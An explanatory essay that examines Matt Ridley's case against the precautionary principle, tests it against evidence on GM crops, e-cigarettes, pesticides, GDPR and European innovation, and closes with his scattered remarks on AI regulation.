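# Matt Ridley's case against the precautionary principle and against precautionary regulation of AI

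## What is the precautionary principle, and what does Ridley object to?

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting on possible harms before scientists have established whether they will occur or how bad they will be. Under the usual version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat. Under stricter versions, the maker of a new product must prove it safe before selling it. Governments began writing the principle into environmental agreements around 1990, and the European Union has had it in its treaties since 1992. Supporters see it as the lesson of asbestos, which did enormous damage while evidence of the harm accumulated. Critics think it keeps useful inventions off the market.

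Matt Ridley, a British science writer, is among the most persistent of those critics. He studied zoology at Oxford, worked for The Economist and wrote a column for The Times. His books include *The Rational Optimist* (2010) and *How Innovation Works* (2020), which he discussed in an interview with the Hoover Institution that year. From 2013 to 2021 he sat in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, as a Conservative hereditary peer. He built his case against the precautionary principle on examples involving crops, chemicals and e-cigarettes. There is now a similar dispute over whether governments should restrict AI before anyone has shown that it does serious harm.

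### The weak form and the strong form

*A British Innovation Principle* (Hewson, 2021), a paper critical of the precautionary principle written for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, gives Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as the widely used working definition. Governments adopted the declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a government facing a threat of "serious or irreversible" environmental damage may not cite "a lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it.

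The version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration is weaker than people often suppose. It rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but it doesn't specify what a government should do instead, and it allows governments to consider cost. Two years earlier, ministers meeting at Bergen in Norway had agreed much the same rule without the words "cost-effective". Read's *How to save the Precautionary Principle*, which defends the principle, quotes the Bergen version.

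The EU treaties make the principle a basis of environmental policy but never define it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to fill the gap with a communication in 2000. It said regulators may invoke the principle only after a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk "with sufficient certainty". Regulators must also examine the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports that the Commission's in-house think tank stressed this requirement in 2016. The European Environment Agency's definition also calls for weighing the pros and cons of action and inaction.

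These are weak forms, which allow action under uncertainty. The strong form requires action and moves the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity. The usual example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. European law contains both forms. For many goods, a regulator must find grounds for concern before acting, but makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before they can sell their products. The Commission's communication treated such approval as one way of applying the principle. Hewson, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, places the principle somewhere between common sense and a licence for unlimited intervention. Much of the dispute arises because critics attack the strong form while defenders argue for the weak one.

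### Ridley's argument

Ridley objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *How Innovation Works* he grants that worrying about unintended consequences sounds sensible, but argues that activists have turned the worry into a way of stopping life-saving technologies from displacing more dangerous ones. On his account, a regulator who applies the principle counts the possible hazards of a new product but ignores its likely benefits and the hazards of what people already use, which they can keep using without applying for permission. The innovator must prove that the product will cause no harm, and gets no credit for showing that it would do some good or replace something worse. New products therefore face a higher standard than existing ones, even when the new products are much safer.

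In a November 2022 speech, Lord Lilley, a fellow Conservative, recalled Ridley's analysis that the precautionary principle amounts to never doing anything for the first time. The speech appears in *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Bill Debate* on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record.

Suppose an old product kills 100 of its users a year. If everyone switched to a replacement, it would probably kill 5 a year, and at worst 20. A regulator who looked only at the replacement would reject it because it may kill 20 people a year and its maker cannot prove otherwise. Rejecting it would probably lead to 95 more deaths a year than approving it, and to 80 more even in the worst case for the replacement. A regulator who compared the two products would approve the replacement without needing to know whether it would kill 5 people a year or 20.

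The arithmetic assumes that people use the new product instead of the old one. If it also attracts people who would have used neither, their deaths count against it, although at the worst-case death rate it would have to attract four such people for every user who switched before the advantage vanished. The arithmetic also assumes that the worst case is known. If there is a chance that the new product kills 10,000 people a year instead of 5, approving it saves lives on average only if that chance is below a threshold of just under 1 per cent. Comparing the two products still makes sense in either case, but the comparison may no longer favour approving the new one.

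A regulator who followed the Commission's communication would have had to consider the harm caused by inaction, including the 100 deaths. The example therefore counts against the strong form of the principle, or against officials who treat the weak form as if it were the strong one. Ridley has sometimes made this distinction himself. In a Lords speech of March 2017, in Parallel Parliament's *EU Membership* (2017), he blamed "overzealous" application of the principle for effectively outlawing safer innovations. He also accused regulators of confusing hazard, the capacity to do harm, with risk, the chance of harm at the exposures people actually meet. He complained that regulators who look only at hazard end up banning chemicals that are safer than coffee and that, unlike coffee, nobody drinks.

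Ridley's objection reflects his view of uncertainty. In an October 2019 speech on Brexit, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *13 Viscount Ridley debates involving the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, he told the Lords that "uncertainty is never a reason for not taking risks or for inaction". The governments at Rio also rejected doubt as an excuse for inaction, but they applied this to preventing harm, while Ridley applies it to trying things. He added that predictions of doom are nearly always exaggerated. Covid-19 arrived within months, and in the Hoover interview he admitted that he had been wrong about pandemics because he had grown so used to false alarms that he paid too little attention to the people whose alarm was justified.

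Ridley still argued, in the same interview, that innovation needs room for trial and error. He said Thomas Edison's workshop tried 6,000 plant materials before finding a filament for the light bulb. If a regulator demands proof of safety before the first trial, nobody can run the trials that would supply the proof. How far this counts against precaution depends on how much is lost when a trial fails, and a failed filament lost Edison's workshop only an afternoon's work.

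Ridley does not want to abolish the principle. In his 2017 Times column, *We must test legislation against whether it impedes innovation*, he wrote that "at its best" it is a good thing and prevents future thalidomide tragedies. At its best, then, the principle means thinking about risks before adopting something new. In his view, it does huge harm when regulators try to eliminate possible hazards without considering benefits or the hazards of existing technology. Thalidomide was a new sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women in the late 1950s, though its makers had not shown it to be safe in pregnancy, and it left thousands of babies with malformed limbs. Ridley's example concedes a lot, because the standard remedy, testing before sale, puts the burden of proof on the innovator. He accepts that burden for at least some products, so the disagreement has to be about which products should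 carry it and how much proof they need.

### The innovation principle and its sponsors

The column was an open letter to George Freeman, a Conservative MP who chaired the government's policy board. In it, Ridley suggested that the party's manifesto include a second principle to complement the precautionary principle. Under it, officials would examine every policy for its effect on innovation, and if they found evidence that a policy would hinder innovation, they would "drop, change or rethink the thing". His examples of policies that had failed this test included European rules on genetically modified crops, vaping and data protection.

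A few weeks before the column, Ridley had asked in the Lords only that regulators "take into account" whether a new rule would stifle innovation that could be beneficial. That would make damage to innovation one consideration among several, whereas the column makes it close to a veto. An official who dropped a safety rule only because it would harm innovation would repeat in reverse the error Ridley finds in precaution, which is to count only one side.

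Ridley wrote that "an abstract principle, however pious, is not going to change anything." In his view, the wealthy green lobby supports precaution, while the consumers who benefit from innovation are scattered and never organise. He therefore argued that reform needs a vested interest of its own, "preferably with a budget". He suggested an innovation commission, modelled on New Zealand's productivity commission, that would examine policies and report on their likely effects.

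Ridley's column credits the innovation principle to the European Risk Forum, which first proposed it in 2013 in an open letter to the presidents of the three main EU institutions. The OECD notes that it has "no legal anchoring", unlike the precautionary principle. The original wording was mild: whenever officials consider a policy or regulatory decision, they should assess and address its impact on innovation. Kurt Bock, then chairman of the chemical company BASF, was milder still in *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014), writing that precaution should come first "where there is real danger and unacceptable risk".

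In the column, Ridley doesn't say who belonged to the forum. Its members included British American Tobacco, Philip Morris, Chevron, Dow, Bayer and BASF, according to *innovation principle trap* (2018) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates business lobbying in Brussels. The group used freedom-of-information requests to trace how the innovation principle got from the forum's letters into EU policy. Twelve chief executives signed a letter in October 2013, and twenty-two signed another in November 2014, the one Ridley cites. Three business lobbies published a joint paper in June 2015, and within months the Commission's research department had put the principle into a working document with that paper as its only source. In May 2016 ministers from the member states endorsed the principle in formal conclusions. They argued over whether to mention precaution at all, and put it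 in a footnote.

The forum's chairman, Dirk Hudig, replied that the tobacco companies had taken no part in the task force that launched the innovation principle. Corporate Europe Observatory answered that British American Tobacco is on the list of participants for at least one meeting with Commission officials about the principle, in 2017. The forum also maintains, as Ridley does, that the innovation and precautionary principles are complementary. But in 2005, under an earlier name, it called precaution "inconsistent with scientific approaches to policymaking". A coalition of campaign groups also argued, in a declaration published by the French medical publisher Prescrire (2019), that the innovation principle is an industry tool and is incompatible with precaution, whatever its promoters claim.

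The innovation principle's origins don't show that it is wrong. A tobacco company can have an interest in a sound argument, and Hewson objects that critics who dwell on the sponsors ignore what new technology does for health and the environment. But the origins do bear on how the principle would work in practice. Nobody has defined "innovation" for use in applying it, and the firms that a rule would regulate are the most likely source of evidence that the rule impedes them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, pesticide makers at a forum event in November 2017 complained about the blacklisting of substances that were either innovative or "indispensable". The group took "indispensable" to mean old products such as glyphosate weedkillers. If that reading is right, incumbents were already using the innovation principle to protect existing technology, which is the effect Ridley attributes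 to precaution.

Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, objected on different grounds. He told the same group that innovation branches like evolution, and that precaution helps a society choose among the branches. Ridley also thinks of innovation as evolutionary, but concludes that nobody can plan it.

### What he asked for in the Lords

Ridley made the case in Parliament mostly as an argument about Brexit. In January 2017 he asked a minister to agree that the EU's overzealous precaution had held back British science. Other peers cried "Oh!" in response, according to Parallel Parliament's *A New Partnership with the EU* (2017).

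Ridley was more careful in his speech of 23 March 2017. The House was debating a report by its science committee, of which he was a member, and he asked for an innovation principle "alongside a sensible version of the precautionary principle". He said he wanted "regulatory reform, not deregulation", and opposed only regulation that makes the world more dangerous. Lord Prior, answering for the government, agreed that it was a time for boldness and talked about research funding, skills and immigration, but he mentioned neither principle in the reply that Parallel Parliament reproduces.

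In preparation for Brexit, the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill of 2018 carried EU laws over into British law but left out the environmental principles behind them. A group of peers wanted to add the principles to the bill and create a watchdog to enforce them. The government instead offered a policy statement and a consultation, and the minister, Lord Callanan, said that an amendment would prejudge the consultation. Read thought a policy statement was a poor substitute because a later minister could easily rewrite it.

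Ridley took the government's side. On 7 March 2018, in an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *European Union (Withdrawal) Bill* (2018), he described the environmental principles as "aspirations" and "not part of the legislation as such". Lord Deben, a Conservative who had voted on many of these laws as a minister, replied that Ridley was wrong because nobody can interpret European environmental law without the principles behind it.

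Baroness Young of Old Scone, a former chairman of the conservation agency English Nature, then brought up genetically modified crops, and Ridley intervened with a study from Göttingen University that found lower pesticide use where farmers grew them. She replied that the principles had given officials a framework for thinking before that study existed. Hers is a good answer, because Ridley's evidence came years after the decision, and a rule for deciding under uncertainty has to work with what people know at the time. But her answer does not settle what they should do once the evidence is in.

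Parallel Parliament's *Viscount Ridley debates involving the Department for Exiting the European Union* records the bill's third reading on 16 May 2018. Ridley told Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, that her speech would do very well as a submission to the consultation. She thanked him, promised to send it in, and urged the House to vote for the amendment. Peers passed the amendment over the government's objections. Hewson notes that the resulting Act committed the government to applying the precautionary principle in environmental matters, with the details to follow in a separate Environment Bill.

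When the Environment Bill reached the Lords in 2021, Viscount Trenchard tried to remove the principle, but Ridley did not. UK Parliament's *Environment Bill* papers show Trenchard proposing to replace the word "precautionary" with "proportionality". In *If it is bad for the environment*, Baroness Jones (2021) answered the general complaint about the principle. She argued that it would of course rule some things out, but that there were plenty of other areas in which to innovate.

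Ridley put his name to Amendment 297A, under which regulations would lapse after five years unless the government renewed them based on a cost-benefit analysis. This would have shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted to keep a regulation. In support, he cited four policies that he said had harmed the environment they were meant to help: the promotion of diesel cars, the push for compact fluorescent bulbs, the burning of wood for electricity, and farm schemes that drew lapwings to places where predators took their chicks. A defender of precaution could use at least the diesel example too, because governments promoted diesel for its lower carbon dioxide emissions and gave too little weight to its other pollutants, which is a failure to consider the risks before adopting something new.

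On the same day, 14 July 2021, the minister Lord Goldsmith told peers that the government would have to pay "due regard" to a policy statement on the environmental principles (Parallel Parliament, *Committee (8th Day)*, 2021). The bill became law that November with the precautionary principle in it and without the five-year limit. Baroness Jones was also unhappy with it, complaining in *The Environment Act 2021* (2021) that the government had stripped out safeguards that peers had added. The law now obliges ministers to consider a policy statement on the principles, including the precautionary principle, an arrangement Read had described in 2018 as "a bare minimum".

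## Does the evidence show that European precaution stifles innovation?

Ridley spent years naming products that he thought the precautionary principle had kept from Europeans. In his lecture *How Many Light Bulbs Does It Take to Change the World?* (2019), he said that the EU's hostility to innovation was his biggest reason for voting to leave, and listed vaping, fracking, genetic modification and bagless vacuum cleaners. The vacuum cleaner example has little to do with precaution. By Ridley's own account, German manufacturers lobbied Brussels to have energy use tested without dust, which suited their machines, and Sir James Dyson needed five years to win his case in court. Established companies can influence any kind of rule, so a case counts against precaution only if officials restricted a product because they doubted its safety.

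### Genetically modified and gene-edited crops

In his 2017 column, Ridley wrote that European approval of genetically modified (GM) crops was so slow and politicised that it had deterred all applications in recent years. As a result, he said, Europe had missed out on Bt crops, which carry a bacterial gene that makes them toxic to certain insects, and had relied more on pesticides. Two years later, in *Excessive regulation means the health and environmental benefits of new technology are suppressed*, he said the EU had "effectively banned" GM crops.

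EU law requires a company to submit a safety dossier for each GM crop, which the European Food Safety Authority assesses before the member states vote. Since 2015, a government has been able to prohibit farmers from growing an approved crop for reasons unrelated to safety, and more than half of them have done so. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a Bt maize that the EU approved in 1998. Spanish farmers grew more than 100,000 hectares of it in 2017, so "banned" is too strong, but one crop in two decades is close to what Ridley describes. The EU meanwhile allows imports of dozens of GM varieties, mostly for animal feed.

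Klümper and Qaim of Göttingen University, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), support Ridley on pesticides. They pooled 147 studies and found that adopting GM crops cut chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent on average and raised yields by 22 per cent. Many of the farmers in those studies grew cotton in countries such as India, where insects do heavy damage. Europe grows little cotton, so it has probably lost less by restricting GM crops than the average suggests.

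Ridley has an even better case on gene editing. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops fall under the GM law even when breeders have added no foreign gene. Crops bred by bombarding seeds with gamma rays stayed exempt. As Ridley pointed out, that process is less predictable than gene editing, and the law favours it only because it is older.

The EU has since moved most of the way towards his position. In 2023 the Commission proposed treating gene-edited plants much like conventional ones if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on such a law in December 2025, seven years after the ruling. Under the agreement, plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide, as Bt crops do, don't get the easier treatment.

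### E-cigarettes

The vaping rules that Ridley attacked in 2017 come from the EU's Tobacco Products Directive. It caps nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre, tanks at 2 millilitres and refill bottles at 10 millilitres, bans most advertising, and requires manufacturers to notify regulators six months before launching a product. Ridley argued that the rules would slow the replacement of smoking by something much safer, and that the EU was in effect "insisting on danger". In the 2019 lecture he added that e-cigarette makers have to test for far more chemicals than cigarette makers do. The directive lends this some support, since the only cigarette emissions it limits are tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. He also blamed drug companies, which he said had lobbied for restrictions to protect their nicotine patches and gums.

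Good evidence shows that e-cigarettes help smokers quit. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to either e-cigarettes or nicotine-replacement products such as patches and gum. A year later, 18 per cent of the e-cigarette group had given up smoking, compared with 9.9 per cent of the other group. If the EU's limits put smokers off e-cigarettes, some of those smokers will die because they kept smoking.

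It is much less clear how many smokers the limits have deterred from vaping. In the UK, according to the Office for National Statistics, smoking fell from about 15 per cent of adults in 2017 to under 11 per cent in 2024, when vapers outnumbered smokers in Great Britain for the first time. This happened under the rules Ridley said would get in the way. Smoking might have fallen faster without them, but nobody can observe what would have happened in Britain over the same years without the limits.

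Britain kept the limits after Brexit, though it could have dropped them. In June 2025 it also banned single-use vapes, which had become popular with teenagers. Any teenagers who vape but would never have smoked count against vaping in the comparison Ridley wants.

### Pesticides

Ridley's figure of 15,000 to 40,000 pages is one chemical manufacturer's estimate of the regulations and guidance that would apply to a new herbicide against black-grass, a weed that farmers increasingly struggle to control. He doesn't name the manufacturer. The upper figure is nearly three times the lower, and readers can't tell from a page count how much testing a company must do or whether the testing is worthwhile.

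There is better evidence that costs have risen. Phillips McDougall, a consultancy, estimated for the pesticide industry that discovering and registering a new active ingredient cost $152 million in 1995 and $286 million in 2010–14. But these figures are worldwide, and they also reflect the growing difficulty of finding new chemicals.

In 2022 British regulators, working under rules inherited from the EU, approved cinmethylin, a BASF herbicide that controls black-grass and was already available to Australian farmers. Ridley had written that few companies could cope with the paperwork, and BASF is surely one of them. The case suggests that the rules delay products and favour very large firms, which is a serious complaint but a smaller one than the claim that they stop products altogether.

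His other objection is that the EU judges pesticides by hazard instead of risk. Ridley wrote that on this basis the EU would have to ban wine if anyone sprayed it on vineyards. EU law does exclude most active ingredients that officials classify as causing cancer or damaging fertility, with narrow exceptions for negligible exposure. But Ridley leaves out that ingredients that pass this stage go through a risk assessment that takes exposure into account.

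He also called the EU's version of the precautionary principle "especially strong". The British Academy's *Legal Aspects of the Precautionary Principle* calls it moderate and says that protective measures cannot be based on a "purely hypothetical approach to risk".

In 2019 Ridley wrote that the European Commission was moving towards a ban on the weedkiller glyphosate and that Germany planned to phase it out by 2023. But in November 2023 the Commission renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years, after the European Food Safety Authority had found no critical area of concern, and Germany gave up its plan for a complete ban.

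### How often are the alarms false?

Ridley chose these cases because he thinks regulators got them wrong, so the cases can't show how often regulators get things wrong. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged regulatory false positives, meaning restrictions on things that later prove harmless.

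Only four of the cases proved to be false positives. One was saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats tumours through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. The others were food irradiation, the American swine flu scare of 1976 and a maize blight. In the remaining cases, the risk had turned out to be real, scientists were still arguing about it, no government had regulated it, or the case didn't fit the definition for some other reason. The three researchers concluded that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

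That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The review set aside cases in which avoiding one risk increased another, and those are the cases Ridley cares about most. He says e-cigarettes are much less harmful than cigarettes, so the review would not count excessive restrictions on them. It would also miss products that nobody developed because approval looked too expensive. In the 2019 lecture Ridley compares such losses to the "unseen" costs described by the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat. He also cites the economist Alexander Tabarrok's argument that the American drug regulator plausibly causes more deaths through delay than it prevents.

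The European Environment Agency collected the opposite kind of evidence in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), fourteen histories of hazards on which governments acted late. British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last kind of asbestos in 1999. The report cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims compared with the 1993 ban. The agency chose its cases with hindsight, as Ridley did, and it can't give an error rate either. But its examples show that waiting for proof can do great harm, and smoking is the only one of Ridley's examples that involves harm on the scale of asbestos.

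### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and gives people rights to see and delete it. Companies don't need approval before they start, but they can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is larger. *Why Europe cannot grow digital giants* (2016), a column reposted by Free Market Alternative, warned that the maximum fine could wipe out a low-margin firm's profits.

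In 2017, Ridley relayed a chemical executive's warning that the digital industry didn't realise what was about to hit it. He predicted that the British regulator's draft guidance on consent would make direct marketing impossible as firms then practised it. Direct marketing survived, partly because the GDPR accepts it as a possible "legitimate interest", so it does not always need consent.

App developers fared worse. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that new launches fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated, using a model of the market, that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Because nobody can tell beforehand which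 apps will succeed, fewer launches mean fewer successes, which is Ridley's point about trial and error.

This is the best evidence he has, though it has weaknesses. Most apps are available worldwide, so it is hard to find a comparison group that the law did not affect. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have depended on the data collection that lawmakers wanted to stop.

Other research has similar findings on competition. In a study of more than 27,000 websites, whose abstract appears in Technology Liberation Front (2022), websites' use of outside technology vendors fell by 15 per cent for EU residents in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites dropped small vendors first, and concentration rose by 17 per cent. Much of this effect had faded by the end of 2018. Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation* reports that after two years EU firms were storing 26 per cent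 less data than American firms. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein found surprisingly little research on the GDPR and innovation, and significant flaws in some of the better-known papers, so they urge caution about the whole field.

### Patents after three EU laws

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reached a very different conclusion. They used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to count patents in the technology targeted by each of three EU measures, before and after the measure: the GDPR, the Green Deal (a climate programme announced in 2019) and the AI Act. They then repeated the comparison using only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, a filter meant to pick out better patents.

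| Measure | Patents counted | EU growth | US growth | EU growth, filtered | US growth, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Computer security and cryptography | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act | Core AI techniques | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

EU patenting grew in every case, and only the unfiltered GDPR figures show Europe behind the United States. The filter reverses that result, but it measures international collaboration as well as quality. Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU" from American and Japanese data to estimate what would have happened without the GDPR. Privacy technology's actual share of EU patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than that estimate, but the difference was well short of statistical significance (p = 0.25).

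The AI Act result provides almost no evidence about the law's effects, because its "after" period is a single year, 2021. The Commission proposed the law that April, the EU adopted it in 2024, and its first provisions applied in 2025. At most, the figure shows that the proposal didn't immediately deter inventors. The Green Deal result doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because large subsidies arrived with them. The researchers say they couldn't separate the effects of the subsidies and the rules, which moved too closely together.

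That leaves the GDPR as the cleanest test, but patents are a poor measure of its effect on innovation. A strict privacy law creates demand for security and encryption, so patents in those fields could rise while other firms abandoned products that use personal data. Few small app developers file patents. The app study and the patent study can therefore both be right.

### Europe's missing giants

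Ridley's broadest evidence is his claim in *How Innovation Works* that "of Europe's 100 most valuable companies, none was formed in the past forty years," as quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *Book Review — How Innovation Works*. In the book, the claim comes just after a reference to *The Innovation Illusion* (2016) by Fredrik Erixon and Björn Weigel, which is probably its source.

The claim is false as stated. Philips and ASM International set up ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, as a joint venture in 1984, and it was worth more than €100 billion when Ridley's book appeared in 2020. By October 2026 it was worth $608 billion, according to Multiples.vc's *Europe's Top 100 Most Valuable Tech Companies*. Companies formed by mergers also count against the claim. Fisk notes that AstraZeneca, for example, dates from 1999. Ridley presumably meant companies that entrepreneurs had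 started from nothing, and he could reply that ASML grew out of an older firm.

With that correction, the pattern holds. Marginal Revolution's *Whose big business?* (2021) quotes a 2021 count by The Economist of 43 companies worth over $100 billion that founders had set up from scratch in the previous half-century. America had 27, China ten and Europe one, the German software firm SAP. The Economist's *The land that ambition forgot* reports that the number of European companies among the world's 100 most valuable had fallen from 41 to 15 since the start of the century. The London fintech firm Revolut has since reached a value of $115 billion, but it remains an exception.

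It is less clear that precaution caused the pattern. In the 2019 lecture Ridley blamed the EU's obstacles to digital start-ups for the lack of a European Google or Amazon. Yet in 2017 he had described the digital economy as the one place where innovation was still "comparatively 'permissionless'", and by then the American giants were already dominant. In *Britain needs to rediscover failure if it wants to prosper* (2020) he reported that Britain had produced twice as many billion-dollar tech companies in five years as Germany, which came second in Europe. Both countries were under EU law throughout. In the same article he blamed Britain's slow planning system, poor infrastructure and low research spending.

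Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a rival explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that Europe's start-ups struggle to raise money, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and companies that want to expand face a market still divided along national lines. A post on TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's blog, endorses her diagnosis and calls the hope that deregulation will produce European AI "magical thinking". Bradford's account explains why the gap opened before the GDPR existed, but it doesn't show that the GDPR did no harm. A review in Jotwell suggests treating the law's effects separately, as something that can be measured directly.

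Using data from 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, Tomić and Dragičević attributed 1.7 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the US to strict regulation, with a margin of error that includes zero. They attributed about half of the gap to fragmented capital markets and about half to the mix of industries, though these shares overlap and total more than 100 per cent. But their regulation index mostly measures barriers to competition, and a rule on gene editing would barely affect it. If precaution had kept new industries from growing, its effect would also appear in the share attributed to the mix of industries.

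Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave Ridley's argument more support in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He complained that many of these laws take a precautionary approach and dictate business practices in advance to avert possible risks. But he gave at least as much weight to investment, energy prices and the unfinished single market, and called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year.

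Some of Draghi's proposals would require more EU law. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that a main criticism of the GDPR is that national authorities interpret it differently, so a firm that complies in one country may have to change its practices in another. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, argues that clear EU-wide rules help firms grow, and attributes part of Nokia and Ericsson's success to common standards in the 1980s and 1990s.

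## What has Ridley said about regulating AI?

Ridley has written about AI for more than a decade, but mostly about jobs and whether machines will turn on their makers. He has said little about how governments should regulate it. He appears to have published nothing on the EU AI Act, licensing AI models or pausing their development, so readers can only infer his views on those proposals from his general argument and a few remarks.

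### Jobs and the Lords committee, 2014 to 2018

In his first columns on the subject, Ridley argued against the fear of mass unemployment. In *It's a good thing we don't all have to dig the fields*, from March 2014, he pointed out that farms had once employed four workers in five and now employed one in fifty, yet more people had jobs than ever. He called very productive robots "the least of our worries". A year or two later, in *It will be no different from the automation of farms or factories*, he called the fear "neo-Luddite". But he granted that governments might have to consider a basic income if machines ever did all the work and the wealthy owned them.

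Ridley sided with the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who predicted in 1960 that computers would work in partnership with people, in his early 2018 column *History shows that technology augments more than displaces*. He neither proposes nor opposes a rule for AI in any of these columns, but in the 2018 one he points out a safety problem, a self-driving car handing control back to a dozing passenger in a snowstorm.

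Ridley was a member of the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the House set up in June 2017 under Lord Clement-Jones. The committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018. It concluded that blanket regulation of AI would be "inappropriate" at that stage, and that existing sector regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. It also proposed a voluntary code of five principles, one of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

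Most of this suits Ridley's general position, but one recommendation doesn't. The committee said it was unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks, whose workings even their designers struggle to explain. Under that rule, a network that read scans more accurately than a radiologist but couldn't explain its readings would be kept out of use, while the less accurate radiologist continued to read scans. Ridley objects to this kind of one-sided comparison in European regulation.

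Ridley didn't mention the recommendation in *A House of Lords report on the opportunities for artificial intelligence*, his Times column on the day the report appeared. He wrote that the handling of personal data had become "the biggest ethical challenge", ahead of jobs, inequality and Hal, the malevolent computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He quoted a warning from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, that "we only have one shot at this". Ridley listed this among the "usual dystopian worries" and moved on to privacy without arguing against it. He thought there was "of course" a sensible compromise on privacy, but he didn't describe one.

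In the column, Ridley also praised Britain's "reputation for getting ethical regulation right, for example in reproductive technologies". British clinics need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority before they can offer IVF, and laboratories need one before they can experiment on human embryos. Ridley's example of good regulation therefore requires prior permission. He could argue that licensing helped in this case because it reassured the public enough for controversial research to go ahead.

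### From the Bletchley summit to 2026

Ridley returned to the idea of a malevolent computer in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI*, published in The Spectator in November 2023, soon after the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He wrote that the world was in "a moral panic" about AI and called the danger of AI going rogue "still fairly remote". He wanted tighter rules for risky virus research instead, and admitted that this put him in "a strange position" because he usually argues that regulation stifles innovation.

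In a September 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, the historian Andrew Roberts asked Ridley whether AI and automation threatened the long rise in living standards. Ridley replied that he worried more about bad policy, and named excessive regulation, hostility to new things and "crony capitalism", which puts up barriers to new competitors. But he was now also "spooked" by chatbots' tendency to make things up. If developers train new models on the false output of old ones, he said, the result could be a "compound runaway misinformation machine". His example was an image generator that had drawn black Nazis. He attributed the generator to Microsoft, but it was Google's Gemini.

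He doubted that this would happen and proposed no rule to prevent it. Later in the interview he listed "getting rid of GDPR" among the benefits of Brexit that Britain had failed to take. Six years earlier he had called personal data the main ethical problem of AI. The two positions are consistent if he thinks the GDPR is a bad way to protect privacy, but Ridley has never said what he would replace it with.

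Ridley's most recent remarks are less about policy. According to the show notes for *Matt Ridley on the Fight to Save the UK*, a podcast by the investor Joe Lonsdale, the two men discussed the AI race with China, and Ridley thinks China is weaker than many people suppose. If he is right, the common argument that slowing down would let China overtake is somewhat weaker. McBride's *How we'll prevent an AI apocalypse* introduces another podcast, in which Ridley used the phrase "Use an AI to catch an AI" to sum up his answer to dangerous AI.

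He expanded on this at the ARC conference in London in 2026, where he predicted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. The Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley* also reports his theory that resistance to AI is strongest in health, government and education, where AI threatens people's status more than their pay. An official who decides on permits, for example, would be defending his standing. The theory may explain some opposition to AI, but it can't explain why the heads of AI companies have asked governments to regulate them.

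### Licensing and pauses

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above some threshold of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence from a company that broke the safety rules. Ridley's Spectator article quotes Altman's testimony that the technology could "go quite wrong", but not his proposal for licences.

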